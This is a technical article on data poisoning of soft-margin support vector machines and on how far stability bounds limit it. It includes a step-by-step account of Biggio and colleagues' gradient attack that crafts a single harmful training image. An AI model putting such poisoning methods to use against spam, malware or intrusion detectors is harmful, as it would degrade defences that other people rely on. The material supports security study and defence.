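# Data Poisoning of Soft-Margin Support Vector Machines and the Limits of Algorithmic Stability

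## What are soft-margin SVMs, data poisoning and algorithmic stability?

A support vector machine (SVM) is a supervised learning method that sorts inputs into two classes. It learns a boundary between the classes from labelled examples, such as emails that people have marked as spam or legitimate. Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik published the soft-margin version in 1995. This version allows some training examples to fall on the wrong side of the boundary, which is nearly always necessary with real data. It became a common tool in spam filtering, malware detection and network intrusion detection.

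Data poisoning means adding, replacing or relabelling training examples to change what a model learns. A learning method is algorithmically stable if it returns nearly the same model when one training example changes. Soft-margin SVMs are stable in this sense and are also an early and well-studied target of poisoning.

### The soft-margin SVM

Take n training examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is a list of numbers describing an input and each label y is +1 or −1. A linear SVM computes the decision value f(x) = w·x + b, with a weight vector w and an offset b, and predicts the class from the sign of f(x). Training finds the w and b that minimise

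½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)).

The sum on the right adds up the hinge loss of each example. This loss is zero when y f(x) is at least 1 and grows linearly, without limit, as y f(x) falls below 1. An example with y f(x) = 0.4 is on the correct side of the boundary but still has a loss of 0.6, while one at −9 has a loss of 10. Edelman and Miller (2010) explain in their lecture notes, *Several Views of Support Vector Machines*, that a plain count of errors is hard to minimise because it is not convex, whereas the hinge loss is convex and standard optimisation methods can handle it. The drawback of the hinge loss under attack is that one badly misplaced example can add as much to the sum as many mild errors.

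The term ½‖w‖² is the regulariser. The lines f(x) = 1 and f(x) = −1 mark the edges of the margin, a strip around the boundary. Each edge is 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, so a small ‖w‖ means a wide margin. The constant C controls the trade-off between a wide margin and few violations. A large C makes the SVM fit its training examples closely, while a small C favours a wide margin and allows more violations.

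Theorists usually write the same problem as the average hinge loss plus λ‖w‖². Dividing that expression by 2λ gives the form above with C = 1/(2λn), or equivalently λ = 1/(2Cn). Strong regularisation means a large λ and a small C. Because the conversion depends on n, holding C fixed while collecting more data weakens the regulariser relative to the average loss. With C = 1, for example, λ is 0.005 for 100 examples and 0.00005 for 10,000. Attack experiments tend to report C and stability theorems use λ, so comparing them requires this conversion.

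Solvers often work on an equivalent problem, the dual, which attaches a weight αᵢ to each training example. They maximise

Σᵢ αᵢ − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ yᵢ yⱼ (xᵢ·xⱼ)

subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C for every i and Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ = 0. The solution gives back the weight vector as w = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ. Each α thus measures how hard its example pulls on the boundary, and C is the most that any α can reach.

The optimality conditions divide the training points into three kinds. Reserve points have α = 0 and normally lie beyond the margin on their own side. Margin support vectors have α strictly between 0 and C and lie exactly on the margin's edge. Error support vectors have α = C and lie inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, so they are "not necessarily misclassified", as Cauwenberghs and Poggio put it in *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning*. They used this partition to compute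 the exact update to a trained SVM when one example is added or removed, and researchers later built attacks using the same method.

Six points in the plane illustrate soft-margin SVMs, data poisoning and algorithmic stability. With C = 1, the SVM solution is w = (1, 0) and b = 0, so the decision value is the first coordinate and the boundary is the vertical axis.

| Point | Label | f(x) | Hinge loss | α | Kind |
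|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | +1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | reserve |
| (−2, 0) | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | reserve |
| (1, −1) | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | margin support vector |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | margin support vector |
| (0.5, 1) | +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | error support vector, correctly classified |
| (0.5, 0) | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | error support vector, misclassified |

Adding up αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ over the table gives w = (1, 0), and the positive and negative weights balance. Deleting the reserve point (3, 0) and retraining leaves the boundary where it was, and so does moving that point to (300, 0). But relabelling (3, 0) as a negative example raises its loss under the old boundary from 0 to 4, and retraining then gives w = (0, 0) and b = −1, a classifier that puts every input in the negative class. One label in six is a large share of the data, but the calculation shows that α = 0 describes an example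 only as it stands and can't be used to predict how the example could affect the classifier after someone has changed it.

The data enter the dual only through the inner products xᵢ·xⱼ, so an SVM can replace each one with a kernel K(xᵢ, xⱼ), which equals the inner product of the two inputs after some transformation into another, often much larger, space. The SVM doesn't have to compute the transformation itself. The decision value becomes f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b, and the boundary is flat in the new space but can curve in the original one. The Gaussian or RBF kernel, a popular choice, equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

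### Data poisoning and its threat models

Learning methods like the SVM rely on the assumption that training data and future inputs come from the same distribution. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, call this stationarity and point out that an adversary in a security setting has a strong incentive to violate it.

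Outsiders have many ways to do so. Attackers can plant samples in the web repositories and honeypots (decoy machines that attract attacks) from which malware researchers collect training data. Spam filters learn from user reports, and spammer groups made at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018 to shift Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", according to Bursztein's *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), an account of abuse detection at Google. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make SpamBayes, a Bayesian spam filter, useless. Some detectors for industrial control systems retrain on signals from the running plant, so an attacker who can imitate a faulty sensor can also insert training data.

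A result about poisoning is hard to interpret without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The US standards agency NIST (2025) maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It took its classification of poisoning from work by Cinà and colleagues, whose survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) covers more than 100 papers published over 15 years. For SVMs, the most important features of the threat model are the attacker's goal, action, knowledge and budget.

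An indiscriminate attack aims to raise the error on test data in general. NIST classifies it as an availability attack because frequent errors can make a model unusable. An instance-targeted attack aims to change the prediction on one test point that the attacker has chosen. The attacker may want to keep other predictions accurate, since a drop in overall accuracy would reveal the attack. For example, a targeted attack on a PDF malware detector could add harmless PDFs with the features of one particular piece of malware to the training data, so that the detector lets that malware through. An indiscriminate attack could instead add malicious PDFs full of features common in harmless ones, which would cause widespread false alarms. Some attacks have intermediate goals, such as causing errors on one subpopulation of inputs. Backdoor attacks form a separate family because the attacker must also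 plant a trigger pattern in the test input.

What an attacker can do depends on how the data reach the learner. Inserting new examples is usually the easiest, since an outsider can rarely edit an existing training database. Replacing an example is stronger, because it removes a legitimate example as well as adding a bad one. In a label-flip attack, the attacker changes only the labels, as with the false reports to Gmail. In a clean-label attack, the attacker supplies the inputs and someone else labels them correctly. NIST considers this realistic for malware, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform and antivirus signatures then label it.

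An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the training data, the algorithm and its settings, to black-box, where the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most query the model. Label flipping works even in the black-box case, though an indiscriminate attack may need to flip a large share of the labels. Between these extremes, an attacker may have surrogate data, a separate sample from the same distribution. The attacker can train a stand-in model on this data, craft poison against that model and hope that the poison also harms the real one. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) assumed that the attacker knew the actual training set, which they conceded is generally unrealistic but defended as a worst-case analysis. White-box results seem best read this way, because they don't predict well what a typical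 spammer will achieve, but a defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance fails once the attacker learns the hidden information.

The budget is the number k, or the fraction η, of training examples that the attacker may add or change. Three examples are 3% of a training set of 100 but 0.003% of a set of 100,000, so the two measures can give very different impressions. Defenders can influence the budget, for example by limiting how many examples any one user can contribute, as Bursztein recommends. The threat model must also specify where the poisoned points may lie, since a pixel has a minimum and a maximum brightness, and some features cannot change independently of others. For a linear SVM, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov had to confine their attack points to a bounded region because a single point could otherwise cause unlimited loss.

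### Uniform stability

Stability theory grew out of a different problem, the gap between a trained model's error on its training examples and its error on new ones. The training error tends to be lower because the model was chosen to fit those examples. One classical way to bound the gap is to measure how rich a family of functions the learner can choose from. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) instead uses how sensitive the learning algorithm is to changes in its training data.

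Write A(S) for the model that algorithm A learns from the training set S, S∖i for the same set without its i-th example, and ℓ(A(S), z) for the model's loss on an example z. The algorithm has uniform stability β if

|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S∖i), z)| ≤ β

for every training set S of size n, every i and every z. In words, removing any one example changes the loss at any point by at most β. Replacing an example amounts to removing one and adding another, so it changes the loss by at most 2β.

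Stability is linked to generalisation because a quantity that depends on many independent random draws, and only slightly on each, is almost constant. If the training examples are independent draws from one distribution and β is small, the gap between training error and true error barely varies from one training set to the next. Stability also keeps the average gap close to zero, so the gap is small with high probability. The resulting bound on the gap is tight when β shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Bousquet and Elisseeff proved that soft-margin SVMs without the offset b meet this condition for a fixed λ and a bounded kernel.

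If the loss ℓ only records whether the predicted label is right or wrong, it is always 0 or 1, so β must also be 0 or 1. A β of 0 would mean that the algorithm returns the same classifier whatever the data, and a β of 1 is uninformative. Bousquet and Elisseeff therefore worked with the SVM's real-valued output. The stability of an SVM concerns its decision values and hinge loss, and does not directly concern the labels that a user sees.

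They were interested in how much a learned model depends on which examples happened to land in the sample. An attacker who picks examples on purpose breaks the assumption of independent sampling, so the generalisation bound no longer applies. The inequality that defines β still holds, because it covers every possible training set, including one chosen by an attacker. Replacing a few examples in a large training set should therefore change the loss by only a few times 2β. In 2012, Biggio and colleagues added one crafted image to a set of 100 handwritten digits, and the error of a soft-margin SVM rose from 2–5% to 15–20% in their example runs, despite this apparent guarantee against small-scale poisoning.

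## What does a stability guarantee promise when training data are tampered with?

For a soft-margin SVM without an offset, Bousquet and Elisseeff proved that

β ≤ κ²/(2λn),

where κ is an upper limit on the length ‖x‖ of any input. For an SVM with a kernel, κ² is an upper limit on K(x, x), which equals 1 for the Gaussian kernel. Since C = 1/(2λn), the right-hand side is simply Cκ². It limits the change in the decision value at any input as well as the change in the loss, because the hinge loss never changes faster than the decision value.

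The theorem covers the removal of one example, but an attacker can usually add or replace several. A few lines of algebra extend the theorem to k examples and show what the guarantee depends on.

### From one example to k examples

An SVM without an offset has objective F on the clean data, and the weight vector w minimises F. An attacker inserts k examples, each of length at most κ. The new objective is F′ = F + C·H, where H is the summed hinge loss of the inserted examples, and the weight vector w′ minimises F′.

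The regulariser ½‖w‖² makes both objectives strongly convex. In this case that means that moving away from the minimiser raises the objective by at least half the squared distance moved. Two inequalities follow:

F(w′) ≥ F(w) + ½‖w′ − w‖²

F′(w) ≥ F′(w′) + ½‖w′ − w‖²

Adding them and cancelling the terms in F leaves

C·[H(w) − H(w′)] ≥ ‖w′ − w‖².

The left-hand side can't be very large. When the weight vector moves by some distance, the decision value of an inserted example changes by at most κ times that distance, and so does its hinge loss. With k inserted examples, the left-hand side is therefore at most kCκ‖w′ − w‖. Dividing both sides by ‖w′ − w‖ gives

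‖w′ − w‖ ≤ kCκ,

and the decision value at any input of length at most κ moves by at most kCκ². Replacing k examples takes away k hinge terms and adds k others, which doubles the limit to 2kCκ², or kκ²/(λn).

The dual also helps explain this result. An inserted example adds αyx to the weight vector, and since α can't exceed C, this term has norm at most Cκ. The insertion also changes the coefficients α of the other examples, but the algebra shows that even with these changes, k inserted examples can't move the weight vector by more than kCκ.

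The derivation for insertion keeps C fixed. If the learner keeps λ fixed instead, each inserted example slightly reduces the weight of all the others, and the limit for k insertions becomes kκ²/(λ(n + k)). This is nearly twice the limit for fixed C when k is small compared with n.

The same argument works for logistic regression with a squared-norm penalty, because the slope of the logistic loss also never exceeds 1. Ridge regression uses the squared error, which gets steeper as the error grows, so its limit also depends on the range of the target values. For targets between 0 and B, Bousquet and Elisseeff give β ≤ 2κ²B²/(λn), so an attacker who can enter targets ten times larger raises the limit a hundredfold. The argument fails at its first step for LASSO, because its penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, is not strongly convex.

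### The bound in numbers

The following two calculations are illustrations worked out from the formula, not published results.

Suppose κ = 1, λ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, so that C = 0.005. Replacing one example then moves any decision value by at most 0.01. A test point with a decision value of 1, at the edge of the margin, keeps its predicted label as long as the attacker replaces fewer than 100 examples. This holds for any replacements of length at most 1, whether or not their labels are correct, and even if the attacker knows everything about the learner. But if the attacker replaces 3% of the data, or 300 examples, the limit on the shift is 3. With a million examples, one replacement moves a decision value by at most 0.0001, but 3% is 30,000 examples and the limit is again 3.

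Points further from the boundary have more protection, up to a limit. A classifier with zero weights has an average hinge loss of 1, so the objective after training is at most 1. Therefore λ‖w‖² ≤ 1, which means ‖w‖ is at most 10 and no decision value can exceed 10 in absolute value. Even for the most confident prediction possible, the guarantee stops holding at 1,000 replacements, or 10% of the data.

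The result is very different for the handwritten digits that Biggio and colleagues attacked in 2012. They trained a linear SVM with C = 1 on 100 images of 784 pixels, with each pixel scaled between 0 and 1. An image with 100 fully white pixels and the rest black has a squared length of 100, and an entirely white image has a squared length of 784. If κ² is 100, the bound allows one inserted image to move a decision value by up to 100, while the edge of the margin is at 1.

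If κ² is 784, to allow for any possible image, the limit is 784. The argument about zero weights shows that decision values stay between about −396 and 396, so no change could exceed about 792 even without the theorem. The theorem therefore rules out almost none of the possible changes, and the jump in error that Biggio and colleagues achieved with one image is consistent with it. Their SVM also had an offset, which the theorem doesn't cover.

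The two cases have similar values of λ, 0.01 and 0.005. The guarantees differ so much because the digit set has a hundredth as many examples and the squared length of its inputs is at least a hundred times larger. Dividing every pixel by 10 would reduce κ² from 100 to 1, but training on the rescaled images with C = 1 is the same as training on the original ones with C = 0.01, so the limit falls only because the regularisation is a hundred times stronger.

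### When more data do not help

If a user keeps C fixed, the limit on the effect of one inserted example does not shrink as the training set grows. The bound contains a factor of 1/n, but λ also shrinks in proportion to 1/n and cancels it, so the limit is Cκ² for both 100 examples and 10 million.

The same cancellation happens when the attacker controls a constant fraction η of the data. Replacing ηn examples shifts a decision value by at most ηκ²/λ, which doesn't depend on n. Köhler and Christmann (2021), in *Total Stability of SVMs and Localized SVMs*, prove a more general result of this kind. They compare the SVMs that result from two probability distributions P₁ and P₂, which may describe whole populations or particular training sets. For the hinge loss, a bounded kernel and the same λ, their theorem gives

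|f₁(x) − f₂(x)| ≤ (κ²/λ)·‖P₁ − P₂‖ for every x,

where ‖P₁ − P₂‖ is the total variation norm, the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Replacing a fraction η of a training set removes probability η from some places and adds it in others, so the norm is at most 2η. The resulting limit of 2ηκ²/λ is twice the one from the algebra above but has the same form.

The theorem also allows the two SVMs to have different kernels and different values of λ. This matters for poisoning because practitioners often choose λ using the training data, so an attacker may be able to influence λ too. A change from λ₁ to λ₂ adds κ²|λ₁ − λ₂|/τ² to the limit, where τ is the smaller of the two. With κ = 1, raising λ from 0.01 to 0.011 adds 10, as much as the algebra above allows for 1,000 replacements in the set of 10,000. The theorem doesn't rule out such a shift, but this doesn't show that an attacker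 could cause it.

A user could try to keep the limit low by holding λ high, but Köhler and Christmann note that λ has to go to zero as the training set grows if the SVM is to be consistent, meaning that its risk approaches the best achievable. A point with decision value 1 is guaranteed to keep its predicted class if less than a fraction λ/κ² of the data is replaced, so this fraction goes to zero too. Suppose that κ = 1 and λ = 1/√n. With 10,000 examples, the point is safe below 100 replacements, or 1% of the data. With a million, it is safe below 1,000 replacements, or 0.1%. With λ chosen this way, more data strengthen the guarantee against an attacker who can supply a fixed number of examples but weaken it against one who can supply a fixed share.

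### Unbounded inputs and the free offset

Every limit so far assumes that no input is longer than κ. A linear SVM accepts inputs of any length, so this assumption has to be enforced separately. The derivation gives a more precise limit for one inserted example, which is C times the example's length times the length of the test input. A single outlier a thousand times longer than the legitimate inputs therefore weakens the guarantee a thousandfold. Clipping feature values or scaling each input to unit length prevents this by limiting how long an outlier can be.

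The choice of kernel matters for the same reason. With a Gaussian kernel, κ is 1 wherever the attacker places the point. A polynomial kernel does not fix κ in this way and can make the problem worse. For example, with the quadratic kernel (x·x′ + 1)², an image with a squared length of 100 has K(x, x) = 101² = 10,201.

The offset b causes a separate problem because the regulariser penalises w but not b, so the objective isn't strongly convex in b. Bousquet and Elisseeff left open whether their analysis could include the offset, but a degenerate training set shows that the bound can't carry over unchanged. The set has 10,001 examples whose inputs are all zero vectors, with 5,001 positive labels and 5,000 negative ones. Only b affects the loss, and the best value is b = 1. Relabelling one positive example makes the negatives the majority, and the best value becomes b = −1. This shifts every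 decision value by 2, and neither a larger λ nor more data arranged in the same way would reduce the shift.

Real inputs aren't all zero, but something similar happens whenever regularisation is strong enough to keep w close to zero, since b then follows the majority class. The six-point example in the previous section ended this way, with w = (0, 0) and b = −1 after one relabelling.

The user can fix this by appending a constant feature of 1 to every input and dropping the separate b, which makes the offset one of the penalised weights. This raises κ² by 1, and the theorem then applies. In the degenerate training set with λ = 0.01, the offset is now about 0.005 before the relabelling and −0.005 after it. The shift of 0.01 equals the limit 2Cκ², so no smaller limit can hold for all training sets.

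### Stable losses and unstable labels

In the repaired example, the loss at any point changes by at most 0.01, yet the predicted label of every input flips because all the decision values were so close to zero that a small shift changed their signs. A bound on the change in loss guarantees that a label stays the same only when the decision value is farther from zero than the largest possible shift.

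Bousquet and Elisseeff's estimate of the error on new data also fails under poisoning, because the training examples are no longer independent draws. The estimate adds two terms to a version of the training error that partly counts points inside the margin:

κ²/(λn) + (1 + 2κ²/λ)·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

where δ is the probability, for clean data, that the true error exceeds the estimate.

The bound is loose even for clean data. With κ = 1, λ = 0.01, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the added terms come to about 2.5, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Bringing them below 0.1 at the same λ would take about six million examples. Bousquet and Elisseeff say that their result is informative only if λ is much larger than 1/√n, and here the two are equal.

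A defender can recover part of the argument in two steps. First, the estimate applies to the SVM that clean data would have produced. Second, the poisoned SVM's loss differs from that model's loss by at most ηκ²/λ at any point. But if 3% of the training data are replaced in the same example, the second step alone adds as much as 3 to the bound on the error rate.

### Prediction stability

Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, define a form of stability that concerns the predicted labels directly. Draw a training set S of n examples from a distribution D, and draw a test input x from the same distribution. An attacker who knows both S and x may replace up to ηn of the examples, which produces a tampered set S′. A learning algorithm A is (n, σ, η)-prediction stable with respect to D if

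Pr[some permitted S′ makes A(S′) and A(S) predict different labels for x] ≤ σ.

For example, if n = 10,000, η = 0.01 and σ = 0.05, then on average over training sets, an attacker with 100 replacements can change the prediction for at most 5% of test inputs, even if the attacker chooses different replacements for each input. A bank's lending model faces this threat if a loan applicant tampers with the training data to get his own application approved.

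Hanneke and colleagues compare their definition, prediction stability, with an averaged form of algorithmic stability. The averaged form requires that the prediction on a random test point probably stays the same when one fixed example is replaced with a fresh random one. Prediction stability is more demanding because the attacker can replace many examples and choose them to suit the test point. Uniform stability is harder to compare with prediction stability because it already covers the worst choice of example and test point. It limits changes in the loss at every point and for every training set, while prediction stability limits changes in the label for most points and typical training sets.

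Uniform stability and prediction stability do not imply each other. On the zero-vector data set, an SVM with a penalised offset meets the uniform stability bound, but changing one training label flips all its predictions. Conversely, multiplying all of a classifier's decision values by a million doesn't change its predicted labels, so its prediction stability stays the same, but β can become a million times larger.

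The definition doesn't refer to the correct label. A classifier that puts every input in the positive class is perfectly prediction stable and normally useless, so accuracy has to come from elsewhere. Hanneke and colleagues make this precise. Write ε for the ordinary error rate without an attack, σ for the share of test points whose prediction the attacker can change, and ε_adv for the share on which the attacker can obtain an error. Then

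max(ε, σ) ≤ ε_adv ≤ ε + σ.

The lower limit holds because an attacker can leave an existing error alone, and because two different labels for the same input can't both be correct. The upper limit holds because every error under attack either existed before or required changing a prediction. If a classifier has an ordinary error rate of 3% and an attacker can change its predictions on 10% of test points, the attacker can obtain errors on between 10% and 13% of test points.

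For an SVM without a free offset, the stability bound gives an upper limit on σ. A prediction can change only if its decision value is no larger in size than the possible shift, so

σ ≤ Pr[|f(x)| ≤ ηκ²/λ].

With κ = 1 and λ = 0.01, replacing 1% of the data puts at risk only the test points inside the margin or on its edge. This guarantee is useful if most test points lie well outside the margin. Replacing 3% puts at risk all points with decision values between −3 and 3. That may be nearly all test points, because the hinge loss is already zero at 1 and pushing decision values further out does not reduce it. A defender who has only the tampered data can also use the inequality. If the decision value of the SVM trained on those data exceeds the possible shift in absolute value, an SVM trained on the clean data would have predicted the same label.

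### Bounded influence functions

Statisticians studied contaminated data long before machine learning researchers studied poisoning, and one of their main tools is the influence function. It describes how an estimate responds when a distribution P is mixed with a small weight ε on a single point z. The mixture is (1 − ε)P + εδ_z, where δ_z puts all its weight on z. The influence function at z is the rate at which the estimate changes per unit of ε as ε goes to zero. For an average, this rate grows without limit as z moves away from the rest of the data, whereas for a median it normally stays bounded.

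Christmann and Starwart (2004), in *On Robustness Properties of Convex Risk Minimization Methods for Pattern Recognition*, applied the influence function to classifiers that minimise a convex loss. They gave conditions under which it exists and is bounded, and treated SVMs, kernel logistic regression, least squares and the AdaBoost loss as special cases. One sufficient set of conditions for existence is a bounded kernel and a twice continuously differentiable loss. The hinge loss doesn't meet the second condition because it has a corner at 1. Christmann and Van Messem (2008) later introduced the Bouligand influence function, a modified version for losses with corners, and showed that it is bounded for many SVMs with a bounded kernel and a loss of limited slope. Their main examples were regression methods.

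Christmann and Steinwart concluded that many such learning methods are robust. This is consistent with the poisoning experiments, because a bounded influence function means only that the rate of change is finite, and it may still be large. For an SVM without an offset, the strong convexity argument bounds this rate by κ²/λ, which is 100 when κ = 1 and λ = 0.01. A contamination of 3% could then still shift a decision value by 3. The influence function also describes only the limit as contamination approaches zero, while a single image in the digit experiment made up about 1% of the training set.

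Christmann and Steinwart also obtained results for two measures that are closer to an actual attack. The sensitivity curve is the effect of adding one point to a finite sample, multiplied by the sample size. The maxbias is the largest change that any contamination of a given size can cause. The maxbias is more relevant to an indiscriminate attack on a fixed share of the data, because the attacker can choose many poisoned points together.

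### Stability when some contributors are malicious

Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) study how sensitive a learner is to its honest data when other training data are poisoned. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, they consider a central server that trains a model with N workers, such as phones or hospitals, each of which computes updates from its own data. Up to q of the workers, fewer than half, train on poisoned data but otherwise follow the protocol, and the server doesn't know which ones. At each step, the server finds the N − q workers whose gradients (the directions in which they would change the model) have the smallest spread, and averages only those gradients.

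Boudou and colleagues measure how much the loss at any point can change when one honest example changes and the poisoned data stay the same. Suppose that each worker holds m examples, that no gradient is longer than G, and that training takes T steps of size γ. For a smooth convex loss, the change is at most

2γG²T·[q/(N − q) + 1/((N − q)m)].

They also constructed cases that reach this limit up to a constant factor. The second term in the brackets is the usual effect of one example and shrinks as the workers collect more data, but the first doesn't depend on m. With 15 workers, 3 of them poisoned, and 100 examples per worker, the first term is 0.25 and the second is about 0.0008.

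A three-worker case shows where the first term comes from. One honest worker's gradient is 0, the other's is −G, and a poisoned worker's is just under G. The server averages the two closest gradients, here the first honest worker's and the poisoned worker's. Changing one example can move the first worker's gradient slightly towards −G. The two honest gradients are then the closest pair, and the model starts to move in the opposite direction.

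The instability thus comes from the server's selection rule, which is itself a defence against malicious workers. An SVM that minimises one regularised objective over all the pooled data doesn't have this problem. Its uniform stability bound applies to every training set, so replacing one honest example still moves a decision value by at most 2Cκ² even if the rest of the data contain poison. But this bound doesn't measure how far the poison has already moved the model, and neither does the bound by Boudou and colleagues. They use theirs to limit the average gap between the model's loss on the honest workers' training data and its loss on new data from the same sources.

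The gap can be larger if malicious workers can send the server any message, known in distributed computing as a Byzantine failure. When at least a third of the workers are Byzantine, the extra instability can be of order √(q/(N − 2q)) or more. Unlike poisoned workers, which must commit to a data set in advance, Byzantine workers can watch the training and adapt their messages. In simulations with 15 workers, a tailored Byzantine attack caused a clearly larger gap than the worst-case poisoning for every number of malicious workers from 1 to 7. These theorems assume a smooth loss, so they apply to logistic regression but not directly to the hinge loss, which has a corner.

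## How does an attacker compute a damaging training point?

A stability bound is an upper limit on the damage an inserted example can do. Within that limit, an attacker searches for an example that does as much damage as possible. The search is slow because the attacker has to train a model on each candidate to find out how harmful it is.

### The bilevel problem

Suppose that the attacker has the victim's training set D and a separate clean validation set V. The attacker may insert one example with inputs x_c and a fixed label y_c, and wants to solve

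maximise L(V, θ*) over x_c,

where θ* minimises the training objective on D ∪ {(x_c, y_c)}.

L is the loss of the trained model θ* on the validation set. This is a bilevel problem because the attacker's maximisation contains the victim's training as a second optimisation. The attacker cannot feasibly try every candidate because, even if each of the 784 pixels in a digit image could only be black or white, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ images to test, each with its own training run.

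An attacker who wants particular mistakes can use the same formulation, but relabel the validation points with the desired wrong answers and minimise the loss instead of maximising it. The attacker can also add variables for several poisoned points, although most attacks optimise them one at a time. Nearly all the methods use a gradient, the rate at which the validation loss changes as the attacker moves x_c. Labels can't change gradually, so attacks that only relabel examples need other methods.

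### The gradient attack of 2012

Biggio and colleagues worked out this gradient for the soft-margin SVM in 2012. They measured damage by the hinge loss on the validation set. The number of errors is closer to the attacker's real aim, but a tiny movement of x_c usually doesn't change it, so its gradient is usually zero and can't show which way to move x_c.

For a validation point x_k, write g_k = y_k f(x_k) − 1. The hinge loss is −g_k if g_k is negative and zero otherwise. In terms of the dual weights,

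g_k = Σⱼ αⱼ y_k yⱼ K(x_k, xⱼ) + y_k b − 1,

where the sum runs over all training points, including the attack point. Moving the attack point changes its own kernel value K(x_k, x_c), which is easy to compute. It also changes the other α values and b, and these depend on how the SVM responds to retraining.

The optimality conditions predict this response without a full retraining. After a small enough move, every training point is still of the same kind as before. Reserve points keep α = 0 and error support vectors keep α = C. The attack point is normally an error support vector itself, because it has the wrong label and lies deep inside the other class. Only b and the α values of the margin support vectors can adjust, and they must do so in a way that keeps those points exactly on the margin's edge. Writing d for a small change and s for an index over the margin support vectors, this gives

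Σₛ yᵢ yₛ K(xᵢ, xₛ) dαₛ + yᵢ db = −α_c yᵢ y_c dK(xᵢ, x_c) for each margin support vector i,

Σₛ yₛ dαₛ = 0.

With 20 margin support vectors, for example, there are 21 linear equations in 21 unknowns. The solution then goes into the change in the validation loss:

dL = −Σₖ [α_c y_k y_c dK(x_k, x_c) + Σₛ y_k yₛ K(x_k, xₛ) dαₛ + y_k db],

where the outer sum covers the validation points with a positive loss. The first term in the brackets is the attack point's own pull, and the other two describe how the rest of the SVM rebalances. (The gradient formula in the paper lacks the minus sign, but the definition of L requires it.)

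The six-point example from the first section shows both effects. Suppose the attacker supplied the misclassified negative point at (0.5, 0) and now moves it straight down by a distance t. The margin support vectors at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) must stay on the margin's edges, so their α values rise from 0.5 to 0.5 + t/4. The bias b stays at 0, and the weight vector changes from (1, 0) to (1 + t/2, t/2). A positive validation point at (0.5, −2) has a decision value of 0.5 before the move. Moving the attack point directly lowers this value by 2t, and the change in the α values raises it by 1.25t, for a net drop of 0.75t. For t = 0.4 the new value is 0.2, and training from scratch gives the same result.

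The prediction holds only up to t = 2/3. At that distance the clean point (0.5, 1) reaches the margin's edge and changes from an error support vector to a margin support vector. There are then three margin support vectors, which in the plane determine w and b completely, so the boundary stays still until t = 4/3. An attacker who extrapolated the first gradient to t = 4/3 would predict twice the actual effect.

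For this reason the algorithm takes many small steps:

1. Copy a training point from the class under attack and flip its label.
2. Retrain the SVM with this point included, using Cauwenberghs and Poggio's incremental method to update the existing solution.
3. Compute the gradient on the validation set and move the point a small fixed distance in that direction.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the validation loss rises by less than a set threshold.

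The starting point has to violate the margin clearly. Otherwise the attack point may become a reserve point, which stops the search. Biggio and colleagues avoided the usual search along the gradient for the best step length because updating the SVM's solution after a long step takes a lot of computation.

### Kernels, and why a linear SVM needs a box

The attack point enters these equations only through its kernel values, so attacking a different kernel only requires a different derivative. For a linear kernel, the derivative of K(xᵢ, x_c) with respect to x_c is xᵢ, which is constant in x_c. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x_c‖²/2), it is γK(xᵢ, x_c)(xᵢ − x_c), which approaches zero as x_c moves far away from xᵢ. The 2012 attack computes the input itself, whereas earlier attacks on non-linear methods produced a point in the kernel's transformed space and left the attacker with no practical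 way to find a matching input.

With a linear kernel, the attack point contributes α_c y_c (x_c·x_k) to the decision value at x_k. The regulariser caps α_c at C, but x_c·x_k grows with the length of x_c, so moving the attack point further out keeps increasing its influence. Biggio and colleagues call the validation error surface unbounded in this case and confine the search to a region around the training data.

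Retraining eventually limits the loss, but only after the damage is severe. If an attacker adds a negative example at a distance r along the weight vector of a clean SVM with b = 0, that example alone has a hinge loss of 1 + r‖w‖. A classifier with zero weights has a total hinge loss of n + 1 on the n clean examples and the added one, so once r‖w‖ exceeds n, the clean classifier has a worse objective than the zero-weight classifier. As r grows further, retraining removes all the SVM's positive weight in that direction. Without a box, an attacker could therefore block any chosen direction with one example, whatever the value of C.

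### One image in a hundred

Biggio and colleagues first tested the attack on two-dimensional artificial data. The two classes came from Gaussian distributions centred at (−1.5, 0) and (1.5, 0), with 25 training points and 500 validation points per class and C = 1. With only two dimensions, they could also train an SVM for each possible position of the attack point and map the damage. With a linear kernel, the search ended in a corner of the box, which ran from −4 to 4 in each direction. With a Gaussian kernel, it stopped at a good local maximum of the hinge loss, which also happened to have the highest classification error in the area. The maps of hinge loss and classification error looked much alike, which supports using one as a substitute for the other.

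The experiment that made the attack well known used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Biggio and colleagues trained linear SVMs with C = 1 to distinguish 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0. Each SVM had 100 training images, and the attacker had 500 validation images. Each run started with an ordinary label flip, such as a 7 labelled as a 1, and then optimised the image's pixels. The bottom of the 7 straightened until it resembled a 1, the lower part of the 9 became rounder like an 8, and the 4 gained a ring of noise like the outline of a 0. Optimising the pixels raised the test error well above the level from the label flip alone, to the 15–20% mentioned earlier.

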